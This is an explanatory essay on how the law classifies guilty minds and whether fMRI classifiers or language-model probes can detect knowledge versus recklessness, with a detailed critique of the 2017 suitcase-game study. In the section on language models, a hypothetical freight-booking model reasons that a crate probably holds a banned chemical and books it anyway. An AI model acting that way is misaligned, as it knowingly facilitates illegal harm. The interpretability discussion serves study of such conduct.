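# Reading culpable mental states from brains and from AI systems

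## Culpable mental states and the tools used to look for them

Mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind", is the mental state that the law requires, besides the act itself, for conviction of a crime. Suppose a courier is on trial for crossing a border with drugs in her suitcase. She admits that she carried the suitcase, so the jury has to decide what she was aware of as she crossed. Her sentence will probably be heavier if she knew about the drugs than if she only suspected they were there. *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain* (Vilares, Wesley and colleagues, 2017) opens with a juror considering this case, then reports on whether brain scans can be used to distinguish the two states.

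The other half of a crime is the actus reus, which consists of the act and its circumstances, and a mental state usually attaches to each part of it. Maoz and Yaffe use larceny as an example in *What does recent neuroscience tell us about criminal responsibility?* The prosecution has to show that the defendant took something, that it belonged to someone else and that he had no permission. It also has to show that he knew he was taking it, that he was aware of a substantial risk that it was someone else's and that he lacked permission, and that he intended never to return it. A single theft thus involves several mental states, each about a different matter, so a question about whether a defendant knew has to specify which fact.

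### The four states of the Model Penal Code

American criminal law once described guilty minds with dozens of loosely defined terms. In 1962 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, issued the *Model Penal Code*, which cut them to four: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence, in descending order of blame. According to *Neuroscience and the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Categories* (Kuersten and Medaglia, 2021), the drafters drew the four states from existing criminal law and scholarship, and described them in the terms of folk psychology, the everyday explanation of conduct by beliefs, desires and intentions. The principal drafter, Herbert Wechsler, was fairly sceptical that science could contribute much to the law. The Code is a model for state legislatures and has no force until one enacts it. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*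 is one such enactment, and *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) reviews the law of twenty-five states whose culpability provisions the Code influenced.

The definitions depend on whether the element is the nature of the conduct, a circumstance around it or a result of it. For the courier, the presence of drugs in the suitcase is a circumstance.

A person acts purposely when it is her "conscious object" to engage in certain conduct or to cause a certain result. Purpose towards a circumstance requires only that she is aware of it, or believes or hopes that it exists. The purposeful courier works for the smugglers and makes the trip to bring the drugs in. In the Code, "intentionally" and "with intent" mean "purposely", so legal intent is narrower than the everyday word, which people often use for anything done knowingly.

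A person acts knowingly towards a circumstance when she is aware that it exists, and towards a result when she is aware that her conduct is practically certain to cause it. Unlike purpose, knowledge does not require that the circumstance or result be her object. The knowing courier watched someone pack the drugs, but she is travelling for the fee and would be just as willing to carry something else. The difference between knowledge and purpose is easier to see with results. A man who bombs an airliner to collect insurance on the cargo aims to destroy the cargo. He is practically certain that the passengers will die, though he does not aim to kill them.

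Under the Code, a person can know a fact without being certain of it. Awareness of a "high probability" that the fact exists is enough, unless the person actually believes that it does not. A courier who thinks a package very likely contains drugs and deliberately avoids looking inside can therefore count as knowing. The Code puts no figure on "high", and nobody has fixed the point at which recklessness becomes knowledge.

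A person acts recklessly when she consciously disregards "a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that the circumstance exists or that the result will follow. Her disregard must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in her situation, so recklessness requires a value judgement as well as a fact about her mind. The reckless courier accepts a large fee from a man she barely knows to carry a locked case. It occurs to her that the case may contain drugs, but she carries it anyway.

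A negligent person is unaware of the risk. The negligent courier takes the same case from the same man, and it never occurs to her that it might contain drugs, although it should. Her failure to see the risk must be a gross deviation from the care that a reasonable person would take. Negligence is hard to detect directly because it consists in the absence of a thought. If a stranger hid the drugs in the lining of her own suitcase and she had no reason to suspect it, she is in none of the four states.

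Proof of a more culpable state also satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, so a courier who acts purposely can be guilty of an offence that requires only knowledge. Where a statute names no mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness by default.

The mental state must be present at the time of the act. The Code defines "conduct" as an action or omission together with "its accompanying state of mind". A courier who first learns of the drugs when she opens the suitcase in her hotel room did not knowingly carry them across the border, though keeping them may be a separate offence. Nor did a courier who knew about the drugs a week earlier but honestly believed, on the day of travel, that her cousin had removed them.

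Nobody can go back and inspect her mind at the checkpoint, so courts normally infer a defendant's mental state from conduct, circumstances and words. She repacked the case so that clothes covered the packets, her fee was many times the price of the trip, and she texted a friend that she would never do this again. Each of these facts has an innocent explanation, but together they may leave a jury with no reasonable doubt. Kuersten and Medaglia regard behaviour, in this broad sense, as the only base evidence that a mental state exists. Neuroscientists and AI researchers have developed tools that measure the internal process that produces the behaviour.

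### Decoding a state from a brain

The usual instrument is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which infers brain activity from changes in blood oxygen. Neurons store little oxygen or glucose, so when a region becomes more active, the vessels around it deliver fresh blood. Oxygen-rich blood gives a stronger signal in the scanner than blood that has given up its oxygen. Researchers divide the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and track the signal in each. According to the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Neuroscience* (2025), a chapter in a manual for American judges, a voxel measures a few cubic millimetres and its signal reflects blood flow to thousands or millions of neurons.

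The blood response measured by fMRI peaks four to six seconds after the neural activity and returns to baseline after about 12 to 20 seconds, according to Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026) in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance*. If a volunteer sees two pieces of information a few seconds apart, the responses overlap, and analysts have to separate them with a statistical model of how each should rise and fall. The signal is also faint, typically a change of less than one per cent. A single thought on one occasion is therefore very hard to detect, so experiments repeat the same kind of event many times.

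*Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) explains how researchers get from such recordings to a claim about what distinguishes two conditions. Suppose a volunteer completes a hundred trials in the scanner. In fifty she is made certain of some fact, and in the other fifty she is given only grounds to suspect it. The researchers label each trial accordingly. These labels have to come from ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of the volunteer's actual state, because the scan cannot supply them.

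Each trial yields one reading per voxel, so a trial is a long list of numbers. The researchers then fit a classifier, a statistical model that sorts new cases into categories after training on labelled ones. The common linear kind, which *Decoding Multiple Sound Categories in the Human Temporal Cortex* sets out in matrix form, computes a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ + b

Here x₁ to xₚ are the readings from p voxels, the w's are weights, and b shifts the threshold. A positive score puts the trial in one category, and a negative score puts it in the other. Training means choosing the weights and b so that the scores best separate the labelled trials.

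With thousands of voxels and only a hundred trials, some set of weights will separate the training trials almost perfectly by fitting noise. Researchers therefore train on part of the data and count only the performance on the rest. They usually repeat this until each portion has served as the test set, then average the results.

Accuracy, the share of held-out trials that the classifier sorts correctly, depends on where the threshold is set, but the area under the curve (AUC) does not. The curve plots the share of true cases that the classifier correctly identifies against its false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals the chance that a random trial from the first category scores higher than a random trial from the second. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and a value well below 0.5 means the classifier tends to rank the trials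 the wrong way round.

Small samples can produce a good score by luck, and a permutation test estimates how often that would happen. Researchers shuffle the labels at random, which removes any real link between label and brain pattern, then rerun the whole analysis. They repeat this hundreds or thousands of times. If only 5 of 1,000 shuffled runs match or beat the real result, luck alone would produce such a result about once in 200 attempts. The test does not identify which difference between the conditions the classifier picked up.

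### Reading a state from a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large system of adjustable numerical connections, that produces text one fragment at a time. The network processes each fragment of the input through a series of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers from the output of the previous one. These numbers are called activations, and they are roughly equivalent to the voxel readings in a brain study. Interpretability research explains an AI system's behaviour by examining such internal computations.

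Activations are far better recordings than brain scans. A researcher with access to the model can copy them all exactly and without delay. Nobody can rerun the courier's brain as it was at the time of the act, but the researcher can, in principle, feed the same text through the same model a year later and get essentially the same numbers. This makes it much easier to meet the legal requirement that the state coincide with the act.

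A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Suppose a company uses a language model to book freight. In some test files, the shipper's papers state that a crate contains a banned chemical; in others, they indicate only that it might. A researcher picks one layer and uses two of its activations, a and b, to keep the arithmetic simple. A real probe would use hundreds or thousands. Training on 200 labelled files gives her the rule score = 2a − b − 1, where a positive score means "stated". She then tests the rule on six files she held back.

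| File | What the papers do | a | b | Score | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | State the contents | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Stated |
| 2 | State the contents | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Stated |
| 3 | State the contents | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.3 | Possible (wrong) |
| 4 | Leave it possible | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Stated (wrong) |
| 5 | Leave it possible | 0.2 | 0.4 | −1.0 | Possible |
| 6 | Leave it possible | 0.1 | 0.8 | −1.6 | Possible |

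The probe classifies four of the six files correctly, an accuracy of 67 per cent. To calculate the AUC, she compares each "stated" file with each "possible" file, which gives nine pairs. The "stated" file has the higher score in eight of them (file 3 scores lower than file 4), so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. She can also run a permutation test by hand. There are 20 ways to assign three "stated" labels to six files, and with these scores two of them give an AUC of 0.89 or more. An AUC this high would therefore occur by chance one time in ten, so she needs more files before she can claim much.

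Even a probe with excellent scores shows only that the information is present in the activations. To test whether the model's behaviour depends on that information, researchers use a causal intervention, which means changing an internal activation and observing whether behaviour changes as predicted. In file 5, the researcher could raise a from 0.2 to 1.2 while the model processes the papers, which lifts the score from −1.0 to 1.0. She predicts that the model will now refuse the booking, as it does when the papers state the contents outright. If it refuses, she has evidence that this activation contributes to the decision. If the booking still goes through, the probe may have found something this decision does not depend on. Researchers can do little of this kind to people. Transcranial magnetic stimulation disrupts neurons with a magnetic coil held against the head. According to the National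 Academies, it acts on an area about two centimetres across, so it affects a vast number of neurons at once.

Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The freight model might write that the crate probably contains the banned chemical, that the customer is in a hurry, and that it will book the shipment anyway. This written reasoning is more like the courier's text message than a scan. It is in plain language, can be read without a probe, and dates from before the act rather than from a police interview afterward. But it is still the model's own output, so its value as evidence depends on how closely the words track the computation that led to the booking.

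## The brain-scan experiment on knowing and reckless states

Neuroscientists had been scanning people's responses to probability and risk for over a decade before 2017. Their volunteers usually chose between decks of cards or guessed which urn a ball had come from, and none of these tasks resembled a crime. The regions that responded included the insula, a fold of cortex beneath the side of the brain, and parts of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Vilares and colleagues knew of no fMRI study that had tried to match the Model Penal Code's mental states to brain activity, so they turned the drug courier's situation into a game and scanned people while they played it. Three members of the team, Jones, Montague and Yaffe, later described the game and its full payoffs for lawyers in *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain* (2020).

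### The suitcase game

The participants were forty adults from the area around Roanoke and Blacksburg, Virginia, half of them women. Each spent about 40 minutes in the scanner and decided 125 times whether to carry a suitcase through a checkpoint. On each trial, a picture showed one to five suitcases, exactly one of which held "valuable content", such as documents or microchip processors. A participant who agreed to carry would get one of these suitcases at random. The researchers called the content contraband among themselves, but did not use the word with participants because it might put off anyone averse to breaking the law.

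With one suitcase, the participant was certain to carry the contraband, and the researchers called this the knowing situation. With two, three, four or five, her chance of carrying it was 50, 33, 25 or 20 per cent, and they called these the reckless situations.

Another picture showed ten tunnels, with guards in none, two, four, six or eight of them. The participant would pass through a random tunnel, so the risk of a search ranged from zero to 80 per cent. Neither picture contained any numbers. Participants never found out whether the guards had searched them or what their suitcase had held, so they could not learn from the outcomes of earlier trials.

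Each trial began with an imaginary $6,000 in the bank. According to Jones and colleagues, getting the contraband through added $2,000, and getting caught with it cost $4,000. Carrying an empty suitcase cost $500 whether or not the guards searched it. Declining to carry cost $1,500, and failing to answer cost $2,500. Participants took home one per cent of their balance from one randomly chosen trial, or between $20 and $80.

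Half the participants always saw the tunnels before the suitcases (the search-first group), and the other half saw the suitcases first (the contraband-first group). The researchers varied the order as a routine precaution, but the order changed what people did. At a search risk of 40 per cent, search-first participants agreed to carry the suitcase on 76 per cent of trials and contraband-first participants on 91 per cent. At a risk of 60 per cent, the figures were 40 and 59 per cent. At 80 per cent, the gap reversed slightly. The team therefore analysed the two groups separately, so each result below comes from one group of 20 people.

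### Training the classifier

The team used the scans from the moment the suitcases appeared. They kept only the trials on which the participant then agreed to carry one, because someone who declines has not carried anything, knowingly or otherwise. Before training, they estimated the brain response separately for each level of search risk and averaged over the levels.

To limit the fitting of noise, Vilares and colleagues used an elastic net, a linear classifier that pays a price for its weights during training. In the standard form, the procedure looks for the weights that minimise

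error on the training data + λ₁(|w₁| + … + |wₚ|) + λ₂(w₁² + … + wₚ²)

The λ₁ term pushes most weights to exactly zero, so the classifier uses only a fraction of the voxels. On its own, this term tends to keep one voxel from a cluster whose signals rise and fall together and discard the others. The λ₂ term spreads the weight across the cluster, so a whole region can show up in the result.

The team used cross-validation, holding back each fifth of the data in turn for testing. They repeated this 40 times and reported the average of the 200 resulting AUC scores for each comparison. All 200 scores come from the same 20 people, so the repetition adds no evidence about anyone else.

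The table gives the classifier's average AUC and share of correct classifications when distinguishing one suitcase from two, three, four or five. The p-value is the proportion of runs with shuffled labels whose AUC was at least as high.

| Comparison | Search-first: AUC | Correct | p | Contraband-first: AUC | Correct | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One suitcase against two | 0.678 | 55.3% | 0.13 | 0.259 | 32.2% | 1 |
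| One against three | 0.924 | 79.6% | 0 | 0.38 | 35.3% | 0.96 |
| One against four | 0.82 | 75.7% | 0 | 0.349 | 34.2% | 0.98 |
| One against five | 0.789 | 71% | 0.005 | 0.287 | 32.1% | 1 |

The team's main result comes from comparing one suitcase with five in the search-first group, where 71 per cent of classifications were correct and guessing would give about 50. Vilares and colleagues call this high accuracy in their abstract but concede in their discussion that it is far from perfect. They add that the result held at the level of single participants and under a stricter form of cross-validation.

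The classifier did not reliably separate one suitcase from two. Vilares and colleagues suggest that the boundary between knowledge and recklessness may be more of a continuum, and that the states become harder to tell apart as the risk approaches certainty. If so, the classifier's score should keep rising as suitcases are added, because a one-in-five chance is further from certainty than a one-in-three chance. Instead, the score peaks at three suitcases and then falls, though the fall may be noise, given the size of the group. The four comparisons also share the same one-suitcase trials, so the three significant results are not independent.

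### Scores far below chance

In the contraband-first group, the classifier did much worse than chance, though Vilares and colleagues report only that it did no better. Its AUC was 0.287, which means it ranked a random knowing case and a random reckless one correctly only 29 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was 32.1 per cent, so reversing every answer would have raised it to 67.9 per cent, close to the headline figure for the other group. Researchers cannot legitimately reverse the answers after seeing the test results, but errors this consistent need an explanation, and Vilares and colleagues do not offer one.

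The permutation test checked only for unusually high scores, so it did not flag unusually low ones. A p-value of 1 means that every shuffled run did at least as well as the real one. In all four contraband-first comparisons, at most about 4 per cent of the shuffled runs scored lower than the real labels. A test that also checked for unusually low scores would have flagged at least the results with p-values of 1.

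Cross-validation can produce such scores without any real reversal in the brain. Suppose a voxel has ten knowing readings and ten reckless readings, and the two sets have the same average. The researcher holds back two of each for testing. If the eight remaining knowing readings average 0.1 more than the eight remaining reckless ones, the two held-back knowing readings must average 0.4 less than the held-back reckless ones, because the two full sets have equal totals. The classifier learns that a higher reading means knowing, which is the opposite of the pattern in the test data. The same happens with every other split that leaves a difference in the training data.

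Differences between people can make this worse. One person's brain images in two conditions often resemble each other more than they resemble anybody else's. If a participant's knowing image is in the training data and her reckless image is in the test data, the classifier may give the second image the label of the first because the two are similar. After the labels are shuffled, a person's two images no longer always have opposite labels, so this problem would reduce accuracy less. This could explain why the classifier did worse with the real labels than with any of the shuffled ones, although it depends on how the team divided the images between training and testing.

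Whatever the cause, a score of 0.287 is poor evidence that the contraband-first data contained no usable difference between one suitcase and five. Vilares and colleagues rely on that conclusion to rule out a simpler explanation of their success.

### What else differed between one suitcase and five

A confound is something that varies with the target state and may be what the classifier actually detected. The most obvious confound here was the picture on the screen, because five suitcases look different from one. The voxels that indicated recklessness were mainly in the occipital cortex, the area at the back of the brain that processes vision. Vilares and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a simple visual effect, but note that earlier work also links these areas to uncertainty about current information.

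Their defence is that both groups saw identical suitcase pictures and the classifier worked for only one of them, so the pictures alone cannot explain its success. This argument has some force, but the visual cortex should respond differently to one object and to five, whatever the participant has seen beforehand. If the classifier could not use even that difference in the contraband-first group, something else had gone wrong there, and its failure reveals little about what it relied on in the other group. The same occipital areas did appear in the contraband-first analysis, but only weakly, with no voxel keeping a non-zero weight in more than half of the runs. The groups also differed in more than presentation order, since they consisted of different people, with mean ages of 27 and 33.

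Money is a more serious confound. The payoffs make it possible to work out what each choice was worth on average. The calculations that follow are arithmetic from the published payoffs, not results that the team reported. If s is the search risk, the two extreme cases are:

one suitcase: (1 − s) × 2,000 − s × 4,000 = 2,000 − 6,000s

one of five: ⅕ × (2,000 − 6,000s) − ⅘ × 500 = −1,200s

| Search risk | Carrying one suitcase | Carrying one of five | Difference |
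|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| 20% | $800 | −$240 | $1,040 |
| 40% | −$400 | −$480 | $80 |
| 60% | −$1,600 | −$720 | −$880 |
| 80% | −$2,800 | −$960 | −$1,840 |

Declining cost $1,500 in every row. When there were no guards, a participant who saw one suitcase learned that she would gain $2,000, while one who saw five could expect to break even. A classifier that detected pleasure at the prospect of money could tell these trials apart without detecting certainty.

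Averaging over the levels of search risk nearly matches the two conditions, but only if participants carried at every level. Across all five levels, one suitcase is worth −$400 on average and one of five is worth −$480. The classifier, however, used only the trials on which participants carried. Someone who cared only about average winnings would carry a single suitcase at search risks of 0, 20 and 40 per cent and decline above that, because carrying at 60 per cent is worth −$1,600 and declining is worth −$1,500. She would carry one of five at every level. Her knowing trials would then be worth $800 on average and her reckless trials −$480.

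Real participants showed the same tendency, though less strictly. With no guards, search-first participants carried a suitcase on 99 per cent of trials. They refused more often overall when there was a single suitcase, so nearly all of those extra refusals must have come when there were guards.

The order of the pictures also affects how much expected value differed between the conditions. A contraband-first participant did not yet know the search risk when the suitcases appeared. If the five risk levels came up equally often, her best estimate at that moment was −$400 for one suitcase and −$480 for one of five, a difference probably too small to help the classifier much. A search-first participant already knew the risk and could tell at once whether the news was good or bad. Expected value therefore separated the conditions in the group where the classifier succeeded and hardly at all in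 the group where it failed, a pattern the visual explanation cannot account for. This does not prove that the classifier was using expected value, because search-first participants also differed in other ways at that moment. For example, they could now make up their minds.

Vilares and colleagues anticipated the related objection that the classifier was detecting search risk. Besides averaging over search risk, they looked at the trials with no guards and found the same brain areas. They also removed the effects of the probability of getting caught and got the same results. The areas also remained after they removed the effects of variance in reward, a measure of how widely the possible payoffs are spread.

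None of these controls, as the article's main text describes them, removes expected value. The no-guard trials are the ones where the gap in value is widest. The probability of getting caught is the chance of contraband, p, multiplied by the search risk, and the average value of carrying any suitcase in the game is:

−500 + 2,500p − 6,000ps

Taking out the effect of ps leaves 2,500p, which is directly proportional to the chance of contraband. Variance is a different quantity again, because a single suitcase with no guards pays $2,000 for certain, so its variance is zero while its value is at its highest. A better check would use only the trials with a 40 per cent search risk, where a single suitcase and one of five differ in value by $80, or 80 cents in real money. That would leave at most a fifth of the data, but the study could have included more such trials.

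The brain areas that indicated knowledge included the anterior insula, which Vilares and colleagues link to uncertainty; the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, which they link to deliberation; and the temporoparietal junction, towards the back of the side of the brain, which they link to moral decisions. They take the link to moral decisions as support for the idea that legal knowledge has a moral dimension that mere certainty lacks. But they also warn that the same pattern might appear whenever someone assesses a probability, even if no legal issue is involved. Jones and colleagues are more cautious, and write that this kind of analysis will rarely support strong claims about what a particular region does.

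To test the moral interpretation, Vilares and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with the same probabilities and choices but as a plain gamble, such as drawing a ball from one of two urns. They predict that the insula would still respond and the temporoparietal junction would not. If both responded, that would cast doubt on the moral interpretation.

### Were the participants in the right states?

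Kuersten and Medaglia doubt that the game produced knowledge and recklessness. Participants never had to report how likely they thought their suitcase was to hold the contraband. The researchers inferred it from the number of suitcases on the screen and from behaviour that seemed to fit. People carried single suitcases less often, but that shows only that they saw the risk as high, not that they saw it as 100 per cent. Jones and colleagues concede that they cannot be certain what any participant knew.

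This is a fair criticism of the design, but probably not a devastating one. A participant who has learned that exactly one suitcase always holds the contraband, and who then sees only one suitcase, can easily infer that it holds the contraband. Kuersten and Medaglia cite experiments in which people confused knowledge with recklessness, but those mostly tested whether people could classify the mental states of others in legal scenarios, which is harder than counting suitcases. They also argue that the weak result for one suitcase against two shows that participants misjudged the situations, but a measurement too coarse to detect the difference would give the same result however well participants understood the game. The team could have settled much of this by pausing on a few trials to ask participants for their estimate.

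The timing of the scans is a different problem. The Code requires the mental state to accompany the conduct, which in the game is the decision to carry. The team instead analysed the response to the suitcases appearing, before that decision. Kuersten and Medaglia think this limits what the study can show about legal mental states but does not invalidate it. They take a similar view of the label "reckless". The Code reserves it for a gross deviation from law-abiding conduct, so the game induced uncertainty at most.

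The payoffs add a complication that the two critics do not raise. The contraband was the prize in the game, not just the thing that would make carrying the suitcase a crime, as the drugs do in the courier's case. A participant who faced five suitcases and no guards stood to lose $500 if hers was empty, so she presumably hoped that it was not. Under the Code, a person who hopes that a circumstance exists acts purposely with respect to it. Some of the "reckless" trials might therefore have belonged in the most culpable category if the contents had been illegal.

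Kuersten and Medaglia's main objection is that the game did not isolate the mental states. Participants never had to form a belief about the contraband for its own sake. They had to combine it with the search risk and the payoffs and decide within seconds, and any of those steps could have affected the scan. Search-first participants could assess the contraband risk and decide at almost the same time, because the suitcases were the last information they needed. The slow blood response makes it hard to distinguish the two. Contraband-first participants could not decide until the tunnels appeared.

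The difference between the groups supports this criticism. Someone who sees a single suitcase knows that it holds the contraband, whether or not she has seen any guards. Jones and colleagues themselves say that juries never need to ask how likely the defendant thought she was to be caught. If the classifier had detected knowledge in the legal sense, it should have worked in both groups. Kuersten and Medaglia conclude that it more likely detected something about decision-making that arose when participants saw a high contraband risk after the search risk. This could have been expected value, for example.

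Vilares and colleagues suggest that participants may wait until they have all the information before they work out either risk. That is plausible, but accepting it means conceding much of the point, since the scan would then be recording a calculation that includes the search risk as well. Jones and colleagues favor the explanation that a brain difference was present in both groups but fMRI could not detect it in one. This is also possible, but it makes the claim very hard to refute with this method, because a success is taken as detecting the state while a failure is blamed only on the scanner.

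### The authors' caveats and the question of replication

Vilares and colleagues acknowledged several other limits. Their sample was small and came from one part of Virginia. Nobody in the scanner risked prison, and people outside a laboratory seldom learn exact probabilities. The results might not carry over to other offences, such as tax evasion, and the team did not test purpose or negligence. They do not know whether anyone could classify a person's mental state minutes or years after the event, as a criminal trial would require. The classifier also depended on a common-sense judgement of what someone shown a single suitcase must know, because that judgement supplied the training labels. They call their work a proof of concept and not a usable tool. Jones and colleagues nevertheless draw legal conclusions from the result, though they accept that a larger study might find more or fewer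 differences between the two states.

Vilares and colleagues asked independent laboratories to run further studies with a broader range of participants. Three years later, Jones and colleagues still wrote that future studies might replicate the result, and Kuersten and Medaglia did not report a replication in 2021 either. This experiment's evidence that a scan can separate the two states therefore comes from the 20 people who saw the guards first.

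## Does the law need the two states to differ in the brain?

In Colorado, a person who kills knowingly usually faces 16 to 48 years in prison. A person who kills recklessly faces two to six, and the judge may order probation instead. Two people who did the same thing can receive sentences at least ten years apart because a jury decided that one was practically certain someone would die and the other was only aware of a risk. Jones and colleagues begin their essay with this gap, which they argue is defensible only if knowledge and recklessness are really different states. They argue that the suitcase experiment is evidence of such a difference.

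### From a brain difference to a just law

In outline, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Punishing knowing offenders more than reckless ones is just only if the two groups really differ psychologically.
2. Every psychological difference is also a difference in the brain.
3. The suitcase experiment found a brain difference between people in knowing and reckless situations.
4. The experiment therefore supports the legal distinction.

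The worry behind this question comes from the Legal Realists, American legal thinkers prominent in the 1920s and 1930s. They held that judges use terms such as "proximate cause" as if they described the facts of a case, when the terms record a decision reached on other grounds. Thurman Arnold said the same of "intent" in 1930. On this view, a jury calls a defendant knowing or reckless depending on whether it wants him punished severely or pities him. If the labels do nothing else, people are serving extra decades in prison because of how jurors felt about them, and not because of any difference in their own mental states.

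Jones and colleagues consider introspection too weak a basis for such large differences in punishment, even though most people would say they can feel the difference between being sure of something and suspecting it. They wanted a test that the distinction could fail. They reason that if the labels were a convenient fiction, a scanner should detect no difference between the people who fit them. The classifier did find a difference, at least in the search-first group. Jones and colleagues accept that one study cannot settle the matter, but conclude that the case for abolishing the distinction is now much weaker.

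### How well jurors sort guilty minds

Jones and colleagues also looked for a brain difference because a series of experiments suggested that jurors could not tell the two states apart. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) reviews the earliest of these, which had conflicting results. In 1992, Severance, Goodman and Loftus found that 46 students could reliably separate only the extremes, intent and negligence, and that legal definitions did not help. A few years later, Robinson and Darley found that people increased the punishment at each step of the scale, as the Code assumes. But the researchers showed each participant every version of the same story, which made the differences hard to miss, whereas a real jury sees only one defendant.

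Shen and colleagues avoided this problem in ten online experiments with 1,326 adults from 47 states. They wrote 30 stories in which a man called John causes harm, ranging from coffee spilled on junk mail to a fatal avalanche. Each story had five versions, which differed only in the middle sentence, about John's state of mind. In the reckless version of one story, John drops planks on a bike trail and leaves them there, aware of a substantial risk that cyclists will hit them. Each participant read one version of each story. Nine criminal law professors had already sorted all 150 versions with 84 per cent accuracy, so the sentences were fairly clear to experts.

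In one experiment, 201 participants had the legal definitions in front of them and chose the state that best matched John's. Shen (2020), in *Psychology, Neuroscience, and the Enduring Mysteries of Mens Rea*, gives the full results:

| Participants' answer | Purposeful stories | Knowing stories | Reckless stories | Negligent stories | Blameless stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purposeful | 78% | 8% | 5% | 2% | 0% |
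| Knowing | 14% | 50% | 42% | 5% | 1% |
| Reckless | 5% | 29% | 40% | 31% | 3% |
| Negligent | 2% | 10% | 12% | 48% | 8% |
| Blameless | 1% | 2% | 1% | 15% | 88% |

Participants called the reckless stories knowing slightly more often than they called them reckless. Other participants rated how much punishment John deserved, on a scale from 0 to 9. Without legal definitions, their ratings for the knowing and reckless versions differed significantly in only six of the 30 stories, and in one of these the reckless John got the harsher rating. Adding definitions made little difference, even when they stayed on the screen. Shen and colleagues think the ratings were similar mainly because participants could not tell the two states apart. But participants who sorted at least 75 per cent of the stories correctly did not punish knowing acts significantly more than reckless ones either, so some people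 may see the difference and not think it matters much.

The wording of the stories caused some of the confusion. Some reckless versions said that John realised the harm was "very likely", which a reader could reasonably take for knowledge. In *The Language of Mens Rea*, Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2014) ran further experiments with more than 1,600 people, using different definitions and phrases. When the text said that John realised there was "some risk", correct answers rose from 42 to 70 per cent, according to Shen. Under the best conditions, participants identified 59 per cent of reckless cases correctly, though 70 per cent of the wrong answers still called them knowing. Punishment ratings hardly changed, and Kuersten and Medaglia report that those for knowing and reckless acts still did not differ significantly. The sensitivity to wording troubled Ginther and colleagues because a small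 change of phrase could affect a verdict.

These stories concerned the results of John's actions. A later study, *Decoding Guilty Minds* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2018), dealt with circumstances, such as whether a suitcase contains drugs. Kuersten and Medaglia report that participants correctly identified 81 per cent of the knowing cases and 40 per cent of the reckless ones, or 76 and 58 per cent when the text was more descriptive. Many of the wrong answers were plausible readings of the story. The researchers concluded that ordinary people could apply the Code's categories largely as it assumes, with little or no training. In separate experiments, however, participants tended to treat recklessness as enough for guilt even after being told that the statute required knowledge. Jurors might therefore understand that the courier only suspected the drugs were there and still convict her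 of an offence that requires knowledge.

Jones and colleagues cite this study as part of their evidence that jurors sort mental states badly, although its results are fairly encouraging and it is the closest match to the suitcase game. They also write that ordinary people are barely better than a coin flip at separating the two states, while the classifier was right 71 per cent of the time. The coin-flip description is roughly fair, but the 50 per cent score for knowing stories does not support it, because participants chose from five answers and guessing would have given 20 per cent. A closer comparison counts only the participants who answered "knowing" or "reckless". Of these, 50 / (50 + 29), or 63 per cent, were right about the knowing stories and 40 / (40 + 42), or 49 per cent, about the reckless ones, for an average of 56 per cent.

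But the classifier had an easier task. Its 71 per cent score comes from comparing one suitcase with five, although the team tested it on reckless situations with two to five suitcases. It had to distinguish a certainty from a one-in-five chance, while the readers had to distinguish "almost certain" from phrases like "very likely". When comparing one suitcase with two, the classifier was right 55 per cent of the time, about the same as the readers.

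### What the scan adds

It seems right that unequal punishment needs a real difference behind it, but that difference need not be a natural boundary. A speed limit of 70 can be justified even though nothing special happens to a car at 71. To separate knowledge from recklessness, the law needs a real quantity, such as how likely the defendant thought the harm was, and a reason to punish more at the top of the range. One reason is that someone who acts believing a death is practically certain accepts far more expected harm than someone who takes a one-in-five risk. Wechsler, the Code's main drafter, defended mental-state requirements on similarly practical grounds. He argued that the threat of punishment cannot deter people who neither are nor ought to be aware of what makes their conduct harmful, and that their conduct does not show them to be unusually dangerous. Neither the comparison of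 expected harm nor Wechsler's defense depends on brain data.

The assumption that every psychological difference is also a brain difference has a known exception, which Jones and colleagues mention in a footnote. Some philosophers hold that mental states can depend on things outside the head. Suppose two couriers have identical brains and each is sure that her suitcase contains drugs, but someone has secretly emptied one suitcase. Only the courier with the full suitcase knows that she is carrying drugs. This exception has little effect on the argument, because the drugs are present in both the knowing and the reckless cases that the argument is meant to separate.

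The greater difficulty is that accepting the assumption makes the scan unnecessary. If a psychological difference always comes with a brain difference, then good behavioural evidence of a psychological difference already establishes that there is a brain difference. Kuersten and Medaglia call brain data that merely agree with behaviour "neuroredundant". In the suitcase experiment, participants were more willing to carry one of several suitcases than a single one, so they were clearly treating the situations differently, whatever the scans showed. Kuersten and Medaglia add that if the scan and the behaviour disagreed, researchers should doubt the scan. Jones and colleagues did much the same when they suggested that a difference existed in the contraband-first group but fMRI could not detect it.

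But Kuersten and Medaglia also write that no behavioural study has established that people experience knowledge and recklessness as the Code defines them. If that is right, the scan did not duplicate earlier behavioural evidence, and its defenders could call it the first real evidence on the question. But the scan could not replace the kind of common sense that Jones and colleagues consider too weak a foundation for the law, because the researchers relied on it to label their training data.

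Even if every psychological difference has a brain difference, it does not follow that every brain difference reflects the psychological difference of interest. The classifier may have responded to the number of suitcases on the screen or the money at stake. A successful scan can therefore only make the legal distinction more probable, by an amount that depends on how likely the same result would have been without the distinction. Suppose a sceptic begins with even odds that the distinction is real. She thinks the classifier would succeed 80 per cent of the time if it is, and 60 per cent of the time if it is not, because the pictures and payoffs differ anyway. A success should then raise her confidence from 50 per cent to 80 / (80 + 60), or about 57 per cent. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how confounds can weaken the result.

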